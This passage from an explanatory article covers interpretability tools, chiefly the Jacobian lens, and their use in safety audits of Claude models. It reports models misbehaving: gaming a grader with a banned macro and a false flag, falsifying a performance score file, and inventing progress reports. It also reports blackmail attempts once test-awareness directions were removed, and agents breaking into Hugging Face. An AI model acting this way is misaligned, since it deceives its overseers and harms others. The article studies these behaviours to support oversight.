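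The advantage depended on what else the agent could use. If it could search only the pretraining documents, which had taught the model about the biases, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, with reward-model bias. It did not help the agent find significantly more of those habits. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what the model had learned from the documents. Some of its descriptions may have come from that knowledge instead of from the activations.

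In a study of behaviours that nobody had planted, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that descriptions of this type did not improve predictions. Such descriptions may therefore help an auditor who has no idea where to look more than one who already has a proposed cause to assess.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second tool is a refinement of the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to read numbers at filler positions. The logit lens treats a vector from an earlier layer as if it already had its final form. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first estimate what the remaining layers do to the vector. They use a Jacobian, a table that gives the change in each output number for a tiny change in each input number. For each layer k, they average this table over a thousand texts:

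Jₖ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t), for all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

scores = W · norm(Jₖ h(k, t))

W, norm and h(k, t) mean the same as in the logit lens. The average includes later positions t′, so a word can score highly even if the model would not write it next. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects that a vector usually has and removes those specific to one text.

In the toy model that illustrated the logit lens, the rows of W are (1, 0) for "6", (0, 1) for "74" and (0.7, 0.7) for "80". Suppose the later layers, on average, swap the vector's two entries, and the vector at a middle layer is (0.9, 0.2). Without the rescaling, the logit lens gives the three words scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.77, so it shows "6". The Jacobian lens first swaps the entries to get (0.2, 0.9). The scores are then 0.2, 0.9 and 0.77, so it shows "74".

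Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space part of an activation as the closest approximation to it that can be made by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. This part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

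### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens was designed to find words that a model could output, but it also shows intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

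In 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps might have worked only because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped part of the answer. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept, such as the animal, with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model finds the animal before the number. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens also showed the steps in order, with 21, 42 and 49 appearing at successively later layers.

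Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space part of an activation matters more than the rest. They obtained vectors for various concepts without using the lens, split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately in Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the other, they asked it two-step questions.

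| Experiment | Measure of success | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | Swapped-in item among the five likeliest answers | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | Answer changes to match the swap | 61% | 28% |

On the two-step questions, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part at its original values, so most of the remainder's effect came through the J-space. Yet the J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vectors' variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15 per cent in the second. Variance is therefore a poor guide to importance, and a description that recovers 70 per cent of an activation's variance could still miss a small component that decides the answer.

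Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another in 16 kinds of question, for example France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The model's answer changed to match the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap, particularly numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or store them in directions that do not match single words.

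### What the model can do without its J-space

A model can use the same fact through the J-space in one task and without the J-space in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

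An experiment on line length gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.5 tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line in the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens while it does so. They appear when someone asks for the count. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reported count from 46 to 65 but did not move the line break.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more generally. At every position across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was likely to write next. The table shows the results of the heaviest suppression.

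| Scores stayed close to normal | Scores fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions (close to zero) |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Summaries and translations |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Picking the odd one out | Sonnets |

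Most of the tasks on the left only require the model to choose or find an answer, while those on the right require it to produce one. Some of the loss may therefore come from damage to the model's choice of words, since the exception covered only words about to appear, not those needed later in the answer. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that writing down intermediate results saves the model from holding them in its activations.

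Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the research, points out that this is a share of the variance, not of the information. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers have no concepts of the kind the lens detects or the lens fails to find them. They warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space if enough practice had made it automatic.

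### Findings from audits before release

Anthropic has used both tools in safety audits of new models and has reported some findings in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks at release. In one case from the Claude Mythos Preview card, the instructions for a training task banned macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable to state that it had not. It gave no reason in its text. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

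In another case, first described in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent gave the model invented search results, including a claim that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. The Jacobian lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a token inside the fake results. This suggests that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate a model through material it reads), though its answer never mentioned this.

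In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that contained the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The transcript alone shows that the model falsified the score, and the lens adds evidence that the model represented the edit as dishonest while making it.

Another case from this audit shows how a second method can correct a plausible misreading of the descriptions. The model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They then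 traced the connections between features and found that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool, and relied more on that number than on the tool's result.

The most direct evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from a version of the blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words and related ones, and ran the test 180 times. The share of responses that explicitly called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13.

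The model wrote its suspicion in its reasoning in most of the original runs, so a reader would usually have seen it. The model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93 per cent of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. The intervention shows that these activations contributed to the good behaviour, which reading the reasoning could not show. But removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and the model may reason differently if it has not written that it is in a test.

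The lens can also show a conflict that is missing from the written answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the option it normally rejects. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. Immediately after the forced choice, however, the word "BUT" was far more prominent in the lens than when they forced the option the model prefers.

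### Reviews and attempts to repeat the results

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the Jacobian lens. One was Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he finds it convincing that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about the memory's finer structure and thinks some of the evidence has other explanations.

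Nanda's objections concern what an auditor can conclude from a reading. He expects many false alarms, and he expects the lens to miss important concepts that no single token names. He would use it to suggest explanations, then confirm them with other methods. He is wary of the blackmail result because the intervention may simply stop the model from writing certain words. He also doubts how far success on models with planted objectives carries over to ordinary ones, since the training that plants an objective can make the model represent its subject all the time.

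Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | Swaps had a weak effect in the right direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Two-step facts | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
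| Planned rhymes | Not replicated |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to experimental errors or a weaker model. On the two-step facts, he suspects the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. Still, the experiments that failed or gave unclear results are the ones that most directly concern hidden sequential steps. The Jacobian lens evidence for such steps comes mainly from Claude. Brauer and colleagues' swaps at filler positions in DeepSeek V3 support a similar conclusion using a different method.

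*J-Space* reports a smaller test, which tried a version of the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, while with the logit lens "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The result comes from a single prompt, but it fits the claim that the newer Jacobian lens works at earlier layers.

*J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result. The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested on the smallest version of GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 on the next size up. The author, a self-described beginner, mostly measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. That is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, which is meant to find concepts that may not appear in the output. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer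 to its purpose. But GPT-2 is very small and suits the logit lens unusually well, and the experiment did not look for hidden intermediate steps.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions in which a small change grows as it passes through the layers and has consistent effects across positions. The study finds such features in open language models more effectively with the lens than with standard alternatives, but takes no position on whether they form a workspace. Because the lens favours consistent effects, a calculation whose effects vary with the context could matter a great deal to one answer and still be hard to find with this tool.

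The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised systems at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, reviewed the work with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They welcome the parallel but object that the first draft did not show ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They also consider 25 concepts a lot, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four, and note that Claude largely lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity.

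Gurnee and colleagues responded to some of these points with further experiments. They mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activations changed gradually with the mixture, but from just over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply from one country to the other. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two at any single layer. The figure of 25 therefore counts many overlapping words for the same few ideas. Anyone reading a list of words from the lens has to allow for the same overlap, because the list does not show how the words relate to each other.

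### Who can repeat the readings

Both tools require activations, and the Jacobian lens also requires running the model backwards to calculate how its layers respond to small changes. Customers of a closed model can't see its activations or run it backwards. The published readings of Claude come from Anthropic's researchers, and Nanda had to use Qwen to test their claims even though Anthropic had invited the review and sent him an advance draft.

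Outsiders sometimes cannot reproduce even the behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Editing its activations so that the descriptions referred to a penalty made odd answers more common. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

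Open models are much easier to study. Anthropic has released code for both methods and trained autoencoders for several open models, and anyone can try the tools in a web browser on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, provides ready-made Jacobian lenses for eight models. Computing requirements are a bigger obstacle for the autoencoders. The main stage of training the one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Nanda's lens for Qwen needed only 25 short texts.

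These open tools do not directly help when an incident involves a closed model. In METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, the investigators had transcripts but no access to the main model, so they could not rerun it with an altered prompt or look for signs of a motive in its activations. The access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later in the year could give some outsiders more access.

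The same lack of access limited the September 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. Pachocki replied for OpenAI about the model's computational depth, but his reply does not establish how much reasoning Astra does without writing it out. To measure that, researchers would have to look for unwritten intermediate results in the model's activations.
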